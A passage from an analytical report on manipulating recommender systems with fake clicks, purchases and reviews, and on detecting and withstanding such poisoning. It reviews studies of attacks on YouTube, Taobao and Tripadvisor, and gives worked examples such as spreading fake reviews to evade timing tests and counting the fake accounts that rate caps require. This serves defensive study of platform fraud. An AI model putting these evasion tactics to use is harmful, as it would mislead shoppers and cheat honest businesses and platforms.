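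Those 200 videos had more than 600,000 past views in total, but the paper doesn't measure how many people later saw the promoted videos or clicked on them. The anchors were also small by YouTube's standards, with 500 to 10,000 views each. Yang and Gong avoided videos with over a million views because they lacked the time or computing power to attack them.

The number of fake co-visits needed for each place on a list is also unclear. The server could make about 100,000 in three weeks, at 2,400 every 12 hours, but the paper doesn't specify whether this limit applied to each target or to all 40 together. A place on a list took up to about 500 fake co-visits if each target had its own 100,000, or about 13 if the targets shared them equally.

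The demotion results are harder to interpret than the promotion results. Recommendation lists change all the time, so some targets would have dropped off without an attack, and the paper doesn't report how often unattacked videos dropped off. This matters less for promotion, because a randomly chosen video is very unlikely to join 200 lists by chance.

Yang and Gong also attacked YouTube's personal recommendations, using 25 of their own accounts as victims. Each account watched up to 100 random videos and liked or subscribed to some of them. The attacker needed to know only the likes and subscriptions, which were public. As the number of fake co-visits rose, the chosen video entered the top ten for more accounts. These accounts were new, and a user with years of history would probably be harder to influence.

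The attack had more limited results on the other four sites.

| Site | Places on the list | Result of promotion | What limited the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | 5 | Fewer anchors than on YouTube, and a smaller share of them changed | eBay hid view counts and gave much less weight to visitors without an account |
| Amazon | 4 | Some lists changed | After about five sales in a certain period, a list based on purchases replaced the one based on views |
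| Yelp | 3 | An average target joined the lists of more than 20 restaurants | Only restaurants in the same city appeared together, and some places on the lists never changed |
| LinkedIn | Not stated | An average target joined about 15 more lists | Accounts needed detailed personal information |

The Amazon results cover only slow sellers, because Yang and Gong left out products whose recommendation lists switched to being based on purchases during the experiment. The switch probably protected the more popular products, since fake views don't affect such lists.

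Yelp is the most like a booking site, because hotels mainly compete with others in the same place. The experiment used restaurants in four large American cities, where 20 lists are a small share. In a town with 40 hotels, 20 lists would put the Mill beside half of its competitors. Yang and Gong suspected that the places that never changed belonged to advertisers, or that Yelp also used other information, such as reviews.

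The researchers kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies. In discussing ethics, they considered the risk to the sites and their users, but not to the sellers and restaurants whose items they tried to push off the lists. All five companies have changed their recommenders since 2017, so the same attack might have much less effect today, or none.

A later study found that an attacker may not need fake accounts. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, examined attacks that tamper with unencrypted web pages to make real users' browsers visit the target item without the users knowing. They tested promotion attacks on live recommenders and concluded that manipulation was feasible and sometimes effective. To protect real users, they tested the page tampering only on accounts they had created.

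This attack is worrying for an operator who looks for fake customers, because the customers are real and only some of their clicks are false. But it depends on unencrypted pages, which are much less common now.

Zhang and colleagues also collected public data from YouTube, Yelp, the Chinese shopping site Taobao and an app store, and trained models to predict whether one item would appear on another's recommendation list. The best predictor on all four sites was how many recommendations the two items already had in common. The predictions were mostly accurate, but the test data contained equal numbers of recommended and unrecommended pairs. On a real site almost all pairs are unrecommended, so the same models would raise many more false alarms. Even so, outsiders can learn something about how a live recommender works without seeing its internal data.

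### Fake clicks at Alibaba

Sellers have used a similar attack on Alibaba's Taobao platform. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls it "Ride Item's Coattails". Fake clicks link a low-quality product to a popular one, so that the recommender suggests the low-quality product to people interested in the popular one.

*Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which has Alibaba co-authors, explains that organised groups usually make fake clicks. The larger of its two datasets contains 3.1 million clicks by about 996,000 Taobao customers on 382,000 products. About 19,000 of those clicks (0.62%) are labelled as fake. In the smaller dataset, which came from a public competition, 2.86% of clicks are labelled as fake.

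Neither percentage measures how common fake clicks are. In the larger dataset, about 96% of the clicks are unlabelled and could be fake or genuine. The labels are also uncertain. Business experts identified many of the fakes, but the researchers sometimes labelled a click as fake even when the experts weren't fully convinced. Other fakes came from buyers and sellers the researchers hired to stage attacks.

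On the labelled clicks in the larger dataset, the detector that Yu and colleagues built found 98% of the fakes, and 93% of the clicks it flagged were fake. However, about 15% of the labelled clicks were fake. If only 0.62% of all clicks on Taobao were fake, and the detector made mistakes at the same rates, only about 31% of the clicks it flagged would be fake. An operator who deleted every flagged click would delete more than two genuine clicks for every fake one.

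Yu and colleagues tested whether they could find fake clicks on Taobao. Their paper is good evidence that sellers use fake clicks to attack a large recommender, but it doesn't report how far the clicks raised the promoted products in Taobao's recommendations or how many extra sales resulted.

### Sellers who buy from themselves

Faking a purchase costs more than faking a click, but a seller who buys from himself gets most of the money back.

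*E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* studied five markets that sold fake purchases to Taobao sellers. The seller funds a worker's order for a product and records a false delivery. The worker confirms that the product has arrived and writes a review, and the payment then goes back to the seller.

Digital Commerce 360 reports figures that seem to come from the same study. In two months, researchers identified 11,000 merchants generating fake transactions, 4,000 of them on Taobao. The merchandise was worth $3.45 million in total, only about $314 per merchant. Half of the merchants had opened their stores within the previous 18 months, which fits the idea that new sellers have the most to gain from a little false data.

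Sellers with fake sales reached a higher rating ten times faster than other sellers. Some of this difference is expected, because fake sales with good reviews raise a seller's rating directly. But sellers who buy fake sales may also work harder to grow in other ways, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. It also concerns the seller's reputation, not a product's place in the recommendations.

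By the end of 2018, Alibaba had counted at least 2,800 organisations that specialised in faking e-commerce activity, according to Caixin Global's *The Fake Engagement Powering China's Internet* (2019). These included 2,384 group chats on the messaging service QQ and 290 platforms that traded in empty parcels. The count is little help in estimating how much false data reached Alibaba's models, but it suggests that a seller wouldn't need technical skill to buy fake activity.

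If the owner of the Mill pays €100 to book one of his own empty rooms on the booking site, the site keeps a 15% commission and he gets €85 back. The booking costs him €15 and lets him post a review as a verified guest. A rival who wants to post a bad review of the Mill also has to pay €100, but the Mill keeps the €85. Accepting reviews only from paying guests therefore makes it much more expensive to demote a rival than to promote oneself.

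### Readers and ranking models

A fake five-star review can win a hotel bookings by persuading the people who read it, or by causing the ranking model to move the hotel up the page, where more people see it. Economists have studied fake reviews for years, but they have mostly measured reviews, ratings or sales, which don't separate these two effects.

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, found evidence of fake hotel reviews without identifying individual fakes. They compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers could post, and on Tripadvisor, where anyone could. A good hotel should do well on both sites, so a systematic difference between the sites may come from manipulation. They argued that an independent hotel whose owner has no other hotels gains most from faking reviews, while a chain hotel whose owner has several gains least.

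Hotels with a strong incentive to fake reviews had more positive reviews on Tripadvisor than on Expedia, relative to other hotels, and their neighbours had more negative ones. Some hotel owners therefore seem to have faked negative reviews of competitors as well as positive reviews of their own hotels. The study didn't test how these reviews affected either site's rankings, and both sites have since changed their rules and checks.

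*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked the ratings, reviews and sales ranks of Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews through private Facebook groups. The products' average rating and number of reviews rose clearly but briefly when sellers bought reviews. After sellers stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that many of the products were poor and had disappointed customers.

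They also used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to estimate the effect on sales, and found a large increase. That estimate is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of sellers who do and don't buy reviews. But it combines sales to shoppers who trusted the fake reviews with sales to shoppers who found the product only because Amazon ranked it higher, so it can't show how much of the increase came from a biased model.

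To separate the suspected reviews' effect on the ranking from their effect on shoppers who read them, a platform could train a second ranking model without those reviews and use it for a random half of its visitors, while showing everyone the same reviews. Any difference in sales between the halves would come from the ranking. Outsiders can't run this test because they can't choose which reviews the model trains on.

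Readers and models may also react differently to the same text. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) found that readers gave lower ratings to reviews that showed signs of AI use. The same pattern appeared as individual reviewers' use of AI changed over time, and it came mainly from reviewers without an expert badge. In their experiments, telling people that AI had written a review lowered their opinion of it, whether or not this was true. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers described the reviews as based on verified customer experiences, so readers seem to object mainly because they suspect the review is fake.

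If the Mill's owner posts an obviously fake five-star review, readers may ignore it. A recommender that uses only star ratings would still count the five stars, so the review could help the hotel's ranking.

### Counting the fakes

Tripadvisor (2025) says it identified 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024, nearly 9% of the 31.1 million that users submitted that year. Of the fraudulent reviews, 54% were "review boosting", in which owners, employees or others connected with a business post positive reviews of it. Most of the known fraud was therefore promotion, perhaps because people care more about their own ranking than a competitor's, though boosting may also be easier to detect.

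About 360,000 of the reviews that Tripadvisor removed were linked to schemes in which businesses rewarded their staff for positive reviews. The company also warned around 9,000 businesses about offering incentives for reviews. Some incentivized reviews come from real guests describing real stays. These can still bias a ranking model, because satisfied guests who want the reward post more often than dissatisfied ones. Checking that the reviewer had stayed at the hotel wouldn't catch this.

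Tripadvisor detected more than twice as many fraudulent reviews in 2024 as in 2022, according to NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*. But Tripadvisor also adopted a stricter policy and improved its detection, and either change would raise the count even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

How many of these reviews could have affected a model depends on how many appeared on the site. Tripadvisor's automatic checks rejected 7.3% of submissions, or about 2.3 million. Even if all of these were fraudulent, about 400,000 other fraudulent reviews got past automatic rejection. Moderators may have stopped some of them before publication, but Tripadvisor says that moderation happens both before and after posting. The announcement doesn't give the number of fraudulent reviews that were published or how long they stayed up.

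None of these figures include the fake reviews that Tripadvisor never detected. Another 300,000 remain on the site if it catches 90% of fakes, and another 2.7 million if it catches half.

### Reviews written with AI

Tripadvisor also removed 214,000 reviews in 2024, about 0.7% of submissions, because it judged that AI had written them. Tripadvisor didn't say in its announcement how many of these described stays that never happened, and a guest might reasonably use AI to translate an honest review or correct its grammar.

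Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, which let researchers study how access to AI changes hotel reviews. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, Gu and Spann (2025) compared Tripadvisor reviews of Italian hotels with reviews of hotels in Germany and France, where ChatGPT remained available. They report in this early version of the paper that access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews written on desktop devices.

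The 2026 journal version compares 1,930 Italian hotels with 2,979 in Germany, France, Spain and Greece, according to Market Business News. It uses difference-in-differences. If the number of reviews rose by 8% in Italy during the ban and by 10% elsewhere, for example, this method would attribute the gap of two percentage points to the ban. It assumes that the number of reviews would have grown at the same rate in both places without the ban.

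Science Says' *AI-written reviews are more extreme* (2026) gives the main results from 117,816 reviews. With access to ChatGPT, people wrote 2% more reviews, and the reviews were 9% longer and more subjective. One- and two-star reviews also used more negative language. These changes are fairly small and date from ChatGPT's early months, when far fewer people used AI than do now.

Other events could have produced part of the gap. For example, the ban period included Easter, which Greece celebrated a week later than Italy that year. If holiday travel changed differently in Italy than in the comparison countries, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would include that difference.

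Science Says also describes the findings as being about people who use AI to write reviews, but the study compares places with and without access and doesn't identify who used AI. It doesn't show that AI-assisted reviews are false, either. A guest who really disliked his room may have used ChatGPT to write a longer and angrier review.

Such reviews can still affect a recommender that uses review text. If honest guests start writing "unbearable" where they used to write "a bit noisy", the model may lower its score for a hotel that hasn't changed. This is genuine drift, though it may look like a campaign of fake complaints. An operator who deleted every review that seemed AI-written would lose information about hotels, especially from guests who need help writing in a foreign language.

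### After a fake review comes down

Several governments now have rules against fake reviews. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited businesses from creating, buying or selling them since October 2024, including AI-generated reviews of experiences that nobody had. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also bans fake reviews, and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent them. Italy followed with a law in 2026. eu travel tech (2025), an association of travel distributors, commented on an earlier draft of that law, which had five sections on false reviews.

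These laws mainly protect readers. A platform can protect future readers by removing a fake review, but that doesn't necessarily correct the ranking model. If a fake review of the Mill stays up for ten days on a site that retrains every night, ten models learn from it. Deleting it later may not remove all the bias, as with fake clicks.

The timing of removal also matters for other false data, such as the fake reservations that Booking.com blocks. Published totals usually combine fakes that a site blocks immediately with those it removes later.

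Outsiders can partly work around this by recording a site's rankings daily and noting which reviews disappear. If hotels that lose many reviews at once keep their positions for weeks, the model may still be using the deleted data. But those hotels might keep their positions because of genuine bookings, or because the site gives little weight to reviews. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need the platform's training records, which companies rarely publish.

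## How can an operator find the fake customers?

An alarm on overall demand can show that something is wrong, but not which accounts a booking site should leave out of the training data. To find those, the operator has to examine what each account rates, which other accounts it resembles, which hotels and devices it shares with others, when it acts and what it writes.

### Ratings

The simplest check takes the gap between each of an account's ratings and that hotel's average rating, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps. Among the four guests in the first section's table, Ana's average gap is 1.78 and Ben's is 1. On the same hotels, the random fake profile scores 1.5, and the average profile, which copies the hotels' averages, scores 0.17. Ana's strong tastes therefore make her look more suspicious than either fake.

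Most detectors combine several measures of this kind and learn from labelled examples which combinations suggest a fake. Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, objected that the detectors of the time had low precision and needed a lot of training data. Mehta and Nejdl (2009), in *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering*, used principal component analysis (PCA) instead, which needs no labels and exploits the similarity between profiles made from one recipe. In outline, the method has four steps:

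1. Put all accounts' ratings on a common scale, with zero for hotels they haven't rated.
2. Calculate the covariance of every pair of accounts, which measures how strongly their ratings vary together.
3. Find the few patterns that explain most of this covariance.
4. Flag the accounts that contribute least to those patterns. The operator has to decide how many to flag.

Suppose the operator adds three identical average profiles to the table, measures ratings from the midpoint of 3, and keeps only the strongest pattern. That pattern is a preference for the Harbour and the Station over the Garden and the Abbey. Ana and Dev each contribute 36%, Ben and Chloe 14% each, and the three fake profiles nothing. The fakes correlate perfectly with each other but don't share the tastes that divide real guests.

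The method fails if the fakes share those tastes. A single segment profile would contribute 41% of the pattern, more than any genuine guest. It also fails if there are too many fakes. Five copies of the average profile would form the strongest pattern, so Ben and Chloe would contribute least and look fake.

*Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) adds a more direct test, which flags an account if its ratings correlate very closely with those of more than a set number of other accounts. According to the paper, a low correlation threshold will catch genuine users. Even a high threshold can give wrong results when accounts have few ratings in common. Ana and Ben, for example, correlate perfectly on the three hotels they have both rated.

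### Shared hotels and devices

The operator can also treat the data as a graph that links each account to every hotel it has clicked on. Fake accounts working for the same owners click on the same hotels, so together with those hotels they form a dense group. A standard algorithm finds this group by repeatedly removing whichever account or hotel has the fewest links. After each removal, it calculates the density, which is the number of remaining links divided by the number of remaining accounts and hotels. It then returns the densest group it found.

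Suppose 1,000 guests have each clicked on five of 500 hotels, and 30 fake accounts have each clicked on the same ten. The whole graph has 5,300 links among 1,530 accounts and hotels, a density of about 3.5. The fakes and their ten hotels have 300 links among 40 accounts and hotels, a density of 7.5. The fakes couldn't lower that figure by also clicking on famous hotels, because the 300 links would still be there. But real customers can form a dense group too. If 40 wedding guests each look at the same nine hotels in a small town, the group has a density of 7.3.

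Other graph methods start from a few accounts that the operator already knows are fake. They raise the suspicion scores of hotels that these accounts rated, then of other accounts that rated those hotels, and so on until the scores settle. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) notes that a method of this type requires those first labelled accounts but no knowledge of the attacker's strategy.

A platform can add devices, payment cards and network addresses to the graph. Outside researchers rarely have this data, so most published detectors lack some of the best evidence. Even this evidence isn't conclusive, because genuine guests who write their reviews on a hotel's wifi share a network address.

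### Timing and text

A timing test divides a hotel's reviews into periods and looks for one whose average rating is unusual. With $n$ reviews in the period, it calculates

$$t=\frac{\text{period average}-\text{usual average}}{s/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the usual spread of ratings. Suppose the Mill normally gets ten reviews a week, with an average of 3.5 and a spread of 1. Ten extra five-star reviews in one week raise that week's average to 4.25 and $t$ to about 3.4, which chance would rarely produce. If the owner spreads them over ten weeks, $t$ is only about 0.5 each week.

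*Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) criticises timing methods for assuming that an attack is short and for depending on the length of the time period examined. *Detection of Shilling Attack Based on T-distribution on the Dynamic Time Intervals* (2019) varies that length, which helps with the second problem but not with an attacker who spreads the attack over a long time.

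An operator can split each review into overlapping three-word sequences and calculate what share of them two reviews have in common. A high share across many pairs suggests a common author or template. The operator can also use a language model to rate how positive each review's text is, from 1 to 5, and compare that rating with the review's stars. Neither check depends on whether AI wrote the review.

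### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a site has one million accounts, 500 of them fake. A detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real customers would flag 475 fakes and 9,995 real customers, so only about 4.5% of its flags would be correct. If checking an account takes ten minutes, checking every flagged account would take about 1,750 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

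More evidence can change this a lot. The table assumes that 80% of the flagged fakes belong to a dense group, compared with 0.5% of the wrongly flagged customers. It also assumes that 60% of genuine customers have completed a paid stay, compared with 5% of the fakes.

| Accounts the operator acts on | Fake | Real | Share that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged accounts | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
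| Flagged, with no paid stay | 451 | 3,998 | 10% |
| Flagged, in a dense group | 380 | 50 | 88% |
| Flagged, in a dense group, with no paid stay | 361 | 20 | 95% |

Proof of purchase is of limited help, because many genuine customers have an account but haven't stayed anywhere yet, and an owner who books his own rooms would also pass the check. Group evidence helps much more, but how much depends on how many genuine customers are in such groups. If 5% of the wrongly flagged customers are in one, instead of 0.5%, the share of fakes among flagged accounts in groups falls from 88% to 43%.

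The operator can also look for suspicious hotels first, then check only the accounts that reviewed them. If 5,000 accounts reviewed a few fast-rising hotels and all 500 fakes are among them, the original detector flags 475 fakes and 45 real customers. About 91% of the accounts it flags are then fake, though the detector is no more accurate than before.

### Two methods for well-hidden attacks

*Meet trick with trick* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a method called METT. It estimates which links between users and items are reliable, tries to identify the attacker's target early, and then examines borderline accounts with some tolerance for noise. On average, METT produced 17% to 26% fewer false alarms than competing detectors, depending on the type of attack. For attacks that mixed several methods, the reduction was 10% when the attack promoted items and 20% when it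 demoted them.

The benefit of such a reduction depends on the starting rate. If the 21% reported for one type is a relative reduction, it would lower a 5% false-alarm rate to about 4%. On the site with a million accounts, that would still mean nearly 40,000 wrongly flagged customers.

*Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tests how small an attack must be for a detector to miss it. The paper's method, STOP, links two accounts if they have rated at least ten of the same items. STOP then discards accounts that seem least connected to a possible attack, removes links that probably arose by chance, and separates lasting similarities from short-term ones. Finally, it represents each account as a point and flags accounts whose points are unusually far from the centre or unusually close to it. Flagging accounts close to the centre should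 help catch fakes that are too average.

The researchers added fake accounts from seven kinds of attack to three public datasets. In most attacks, the fakes equalled 0.35%, 1% or 1.65% of accounts, and each had 20 to 50 ratings. The table shows the range of results, averaged over the number of ratings per fake. It includes the false alarms of CNN-BAG, a neural-network detector that also found nearly all the fakes.

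| Dataset | Genuine users | Fakes STOP found | Real users STOP flagged | Real users CNN-BAG flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 5,950 | 98.5–100% | 0–1.0% | 0–12.5% |
| FilmTrust | 1,515 | 71.3–100% | 0–0.7% | 0–12.5% |
| Douban | 2,848 | 97.5–100% | 0–0.4% | 0–12.5% |

STOP's detection rate was lowest, at 71.3%, against about six fake customers made with Tang and colleagues' attack. In most other tests, it found every fake customer and flagged almost no real ones.

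These datasets are too small to show how well STOP would work on a large site. Even if a detector flags none of 5,950 genuine users, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.05%. With a million accounts, that rate would wrongly flag about 500 genuine users, as many as there are fakes. STOP also compares every pair of accounts, which took 32 minutes on MovieLens-1M. If the time grows with the number of pairs, a million accounts would take the same server nearly two years. Feng and colleagues suggest comparing each account only with the most similar ones.

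The method also depends on carefully chosen settings. In one test, STOP found about 83% of the fakes when the threshold between lasting and short-term links was 0.45 or lower, and none when it was above 0.5. The researchers set it to 0.5. They could see where detection failed because they had added the fakes themselves, but an operator doesn't know which accounts are fake.

Feng and colleagues reduced the number of fake accounts on Douban to find the smallest attack that STOP could detect. With six fakes, STOP missed all those from Tang and colleagues' attack but found those from every other attack. With three, it also missed the bandwagon and random profiles and those from the CLeaR attack. Feng and colleagues conclude that attacks this small don't do substantial damage, because the recommender's hit ratio hardly fell. But their hit ratio seems to measure the general accuracy of recommendations,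 not how often the target is shown, so three accounts might still move one hotel up the page while leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

### Forty-three suspects

Feng and colleagues also ran STOP on real, unlabelled ratings of Amazon books, ratings of Amazon films and television, and ratings from the Chinese review site Dianping and the Chinese shop JD. Each of the four samples contains a million ratings, and together they cover about 1.07 million users. STOP flagged 10 or 11 users in each sample, 43 in total.

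Some of these users look odd. One JD customer repeated the word "Sure" six times in one review and padded others with punctuation. An Amazon customer gave 14 books top marks, mostly with short, generic praise, and gave one book a low rating, saying they wished it had a better ending. A real reader might do the same. The researchers used ChatGPT to compare the review text with the ratings and treated mismatches as further evidence.

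None of this establishes that the 43 users were fake. Nobody checked their identities, payments or devices, and the paper acknowledges that promotions or gift cards could explain some of the patterns. The abstract overstates the evidence when it says the findings validate STOP's reliability in practice.

The low number of suspects isn't reassuring either. The JD sample has about two ratings per user, so most of its users can't share ten rated items with anyone. If STOP kept its ten-item rule for this data, it had no links to judge those users by. The same would be true of most hotel guests and of fake accounts with only a few reviews.

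On real data, METT found suspected shilling, but also duplicate behaviour by users whom *Meet trick with trick* describes as benign. This suggests that acting alike isn't proof of fraud, though it too depends on how the method itself classifies users as benign.

### New attacks and missing labels

A detector trained on one type of attack may not recognise another. *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023) tested an existing detector on several attacks and found that it worked fairly well on FilmTrust but poorly on Yelp, where ratings are sparser. Against the paper's own attack, precision and recall were about 3% at best. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) found fake users mixed in with normal ones and attributes this to sparse data, which leaves large gaps between genuine users where fake ones can fit.

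Small attacks are hard to detect even when they use old methods. In *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021), PCA found hardly any fake users on the Ciao dataset, whichever attack was used, and a semi-supervised detector found none on Douban when the injection ratio was 1%. Attacks became detectable once they were large enough.

*RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) compared six detectors on five attacks. PCA found at most 6% of the fakes and none of the random profiles, one of the oldest types. BayesDetector, the best detector trained on labelled fakes, found about 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 6% of real users. About 91% of the accounts it flagged were fake, but this precision was high because the test data, like the Taobao detector's, had an unusually large share of fakes (nearly 40%, judging by BayesDetector's error rates). On the site with 500 fakes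 among a million accounts, fewer than 1% of the accounts it flagged would be fake.

Researchers rely on simulated fakes because most datasets don't record which accounts are real. As *Towards Robust Recommendation* explains, researchers usually assume the original data is genuine and add fakes to it. If 0.5% of the "genuine" accounts are fake, a perfect detector will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and a detector trained on this data will learn to accept those fakes.

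Labels from a platform have a different bias. Attackers don't identify themselves, so the known fakes are mostly those that earlier detectors or investigators found. A new detector tested on them may simply reproduce those earlier decisions. *Discovering shilling groups in a real e-commerce platform* used PCA, which needs no labels, to search for suspicious groups among Amazon.cn users, so it had to judge its success by how the groups behaved.

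An operator could have investigators check a random sample of all accounts, flagged or not. But if 500 in a million accounts are fake, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about five fakes, and investigators might miss some of those. Hiring people to stage attacks costs less and gives labels that are certain to be correct, but it only covers attacks the operator has thought of. To estimate how a detector would handle a new attack, the operator can train it without one type of attack and then test it on that type.

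### When the suspect is a real guest

Wrongly flagging real customers as fake does the most damage to businesses with little data. Suppose a guesthouse has 12 reviews, eight of them from a wedding party. The guests all stayed on the same weekend, looked at the same nearby hotels and wrote their reviews on the guesthouse's wifi. The group, timing and device checks all point to fraud, but the wedding explains all three results, so together they are hardly stronger evidence than one. If the site deletes the eight reviews, the guesthouse loses two thirds of its evidence of quality, whereas losing eight would barely affect a hotel with 2,000 reviews.

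The harm to the guests depends on what the site does next. A genuine customer may not notice any harm if the site leaves their clicks out of the next training run. Deleting a review removes an honest opinion, and closing an account could disrupt a trip the customer has already paid for. The operator can therefore accept weaker evidence for excluding clicks than for the other two steps. Before deleting a review or closing an account, it should have a person check the case, tell the customer the reason, and offer a way to prove the stay.

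Proof that reviewers are fake justifies removing their reviews, but not penalising the hotel that benefits, unless payments or messages show that its owner hired them. If the site demoted every hotel with fake five-star reviews, a rival could get a hotel demoted by buying easily detected ones for it.

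## Can a model be built to withstand the fakes that get through?

Some fake accounts will get past any detector, so the operator also needs a model that a few false records can't change much. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* requires such a defence to keep target items as popular as before the attack, keep recommendations accurate, and add only a tolerable amount of computing time. A booking site also needs its models to stay up to date, but several defences work by making a model learn more slowly.

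### Limits on influence

The simplest defence limits how much one account can contribute to training. Suppose the Mill needs 1,200 extra clicks in a month to reach the first page of results, and a fake account can click on it 40 times a month without standing out.

| Rule | Fake accounts needed |
|---|---|
| Every click counts | 30 |
| At most three clicks per account count for each hotel | 400 |
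| At most one click per account counts for each hotel | 1,200 |
| The same, and accounts under three months old count a quarter | 4,800 new accounts or 1,200 older ones |

The cap makes no difference to ratings if each account can already rate a hotel only once. The age rule mostly adds a delay, because the owner can create accounts three months before he needs them.

A cap on an account's total activity limits its filler items, the ones it interacts with besides its target. Huang and Li's single fake account could have up to 50 interactions. If the site counted only seven of them, an attacker would need about seven accounts to add the same amount of data. The cap may not weaken the attack much, since Fang and colleagues found that fake accounts with longer profiles were less effective on film data.

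The site can also give paid stays more weight than clicks. If one stay counts as much as 20 clicks, the owner can replace the 1,200 clicks with 60 bookings of his own rooms, which would cost him €900 at a commission of €15 each. That may be less trouble than running 1,200 accounts. The site should therefore base the weight on how much harder a stay is to fake than a click, as well as on how much it reveals about a guest's tastes. A cap of one stay per customer per month would also force the owner to find 60 customers.

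These rules disadvantage new customers and new hotels the most. Suppose the site averages each hotel's ratings together with ten imaginary ratings of 3.5, so that one or two lucky reviews can't put a hotel at the top. A new hotel with ten genuine five-star ratings scores 4.25. If eight of those ratings come from new accounts and count a quarter as much, the hotel scores only 3.93. A hotel with 2,000 five-star ratings and the same share from new accounts drops from 4.99 to 4.98. The model also learns less about what new customers like.

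Differential privacy formally limits how much any one person's data can influence a model. The operator adds enough random noise during training that one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise. For $k$ fake accounts, the factor is at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the Mill has a 1% chance of appearing on Ana's list, ten fake accounts can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. For 50 accounts the formula gives 148%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), includes differential privacy in its guidance on poisoning but warns that it may make models less accurate.

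### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for a worst case while it learns. In a common version for recommenders, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), each training step looks for the small shift $\Delta$ in the users' and items' factors that does the most harm. It then adjusts the factors $\theta$ to reduce the loss both with and without that shift:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta+\Delta).$$

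Here $\epsilon$ limits the size of the shift and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the worst case. SharpAP, the attack described earlier, uses a similar step to help fake profiles transfer between models.

Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, objected that small shifts in a model's parameters don't resemble poisoning, in which attackers add fake users. Their method, adversarial poisoning training (APT), also adds fake users, but ones that help the model. It estimates how each added user affects the model's error on its training data and designs the profiles to minimize that error.

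Wu and colleagues tested APT against five attacks on four datasets. They report that it improved robustness significantly more than the other defences they tested and usually made the model more accurate on new data. They also prove that APT can raise an upper bound on robustness, which is weaker than proving that robustness itself rises.

The operator designs the helpful users from data that may already contain fakes. These users should mainly reinforce genuine patterns if most of a hotel's data is genuine, but they might reinforce the attack if the hotel is new and has more fake ratings than real ones.

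Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested APR and two later versions, but not APT, in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*. One of the later versions is their own PamaCF, which sets the size of the shift separately for each user. A user with factors of average size gets 50% of the maximum shift, and a user with factors twice that size gets 73%.

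The table shows results for matrix factorisation on Gowalla check-ins. For each attack, the target's exposure with no defence is set to 100. The table also includes GraphRfi, which combines a recommender with a fraud detector.

| Defence | Random profiles | Bandwagon profiles | Huang and colleagues' attack | Tang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| APR | 136 | 153 | 17 | 106 |
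| SharpCF | 138 | 141 | 151 | 142 |
| GraphRfi | 107 | 128 | 87 | 84 |
| PamaCF | 47 | 53 | 10 | 32 |

The comparison is relative because the paper's units are unclear. Its formula defines the hit ratio as a fraction, but its results table uses percentage signs, so the hit ratio of 0.148 for random profiles without a defence could mean 15% of users or 0.15%.

Adversarial training can make an attack more effective. Under the random-profile attack on news data, APR raised the target's exposure to 2.6 times the undefended level, well outside the variation between runs. Its increases on Gowalla were small compared with that variation. On Yelp, APR reduced the target's exposure under all four attacks, by 17% to 66%. PamaCF reduced the target's exposure in every test.

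Adversarial training raised accuracy in these experiments. NIST says it usually makes models less accurate, but is discussing attacks on a trained model's inputs. When there was no attack, ordinary training put 11.4% of the items that Gowalla users later chose in their top 20 recommendations, compared with 13.1% for APR and 13.5% for PamaCF. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a proof for a simplified recommender with one item. The proof compares errors after the same number of training rounds, but adding a second loss also makes each training step larger, so some of the advantage may just be faster learning.

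The attackers in these tests didn't design their profiles around the defence. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) designed profiles around GraphRfi and showed in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* that it was still vulnerable. They attribute this to its fraud detector, which needs correctly labelled accounts that are hard to get in practice.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, propose a defence that trains three recommenders together. When two of them predict the same rating for a user and an item, that rating becomes extra training data for the third. The researchers also let an attacker refine fake profiles against the defended model over several rounds. This produced a stronger attack than preparing the profiles against an undefended model, so testing a defence only on standard attacks may overstate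 how well it works.

### A guarantee by vote

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, tried to end this contest with a guarantee that covers every possible set of fake profiles, up to a stated number. PORE works with any recommender:

1. Draw many random samples of users, each with the same number of users.
2. Train a separate recommender on each sample, and let it recommend a few items to each user in its sample.
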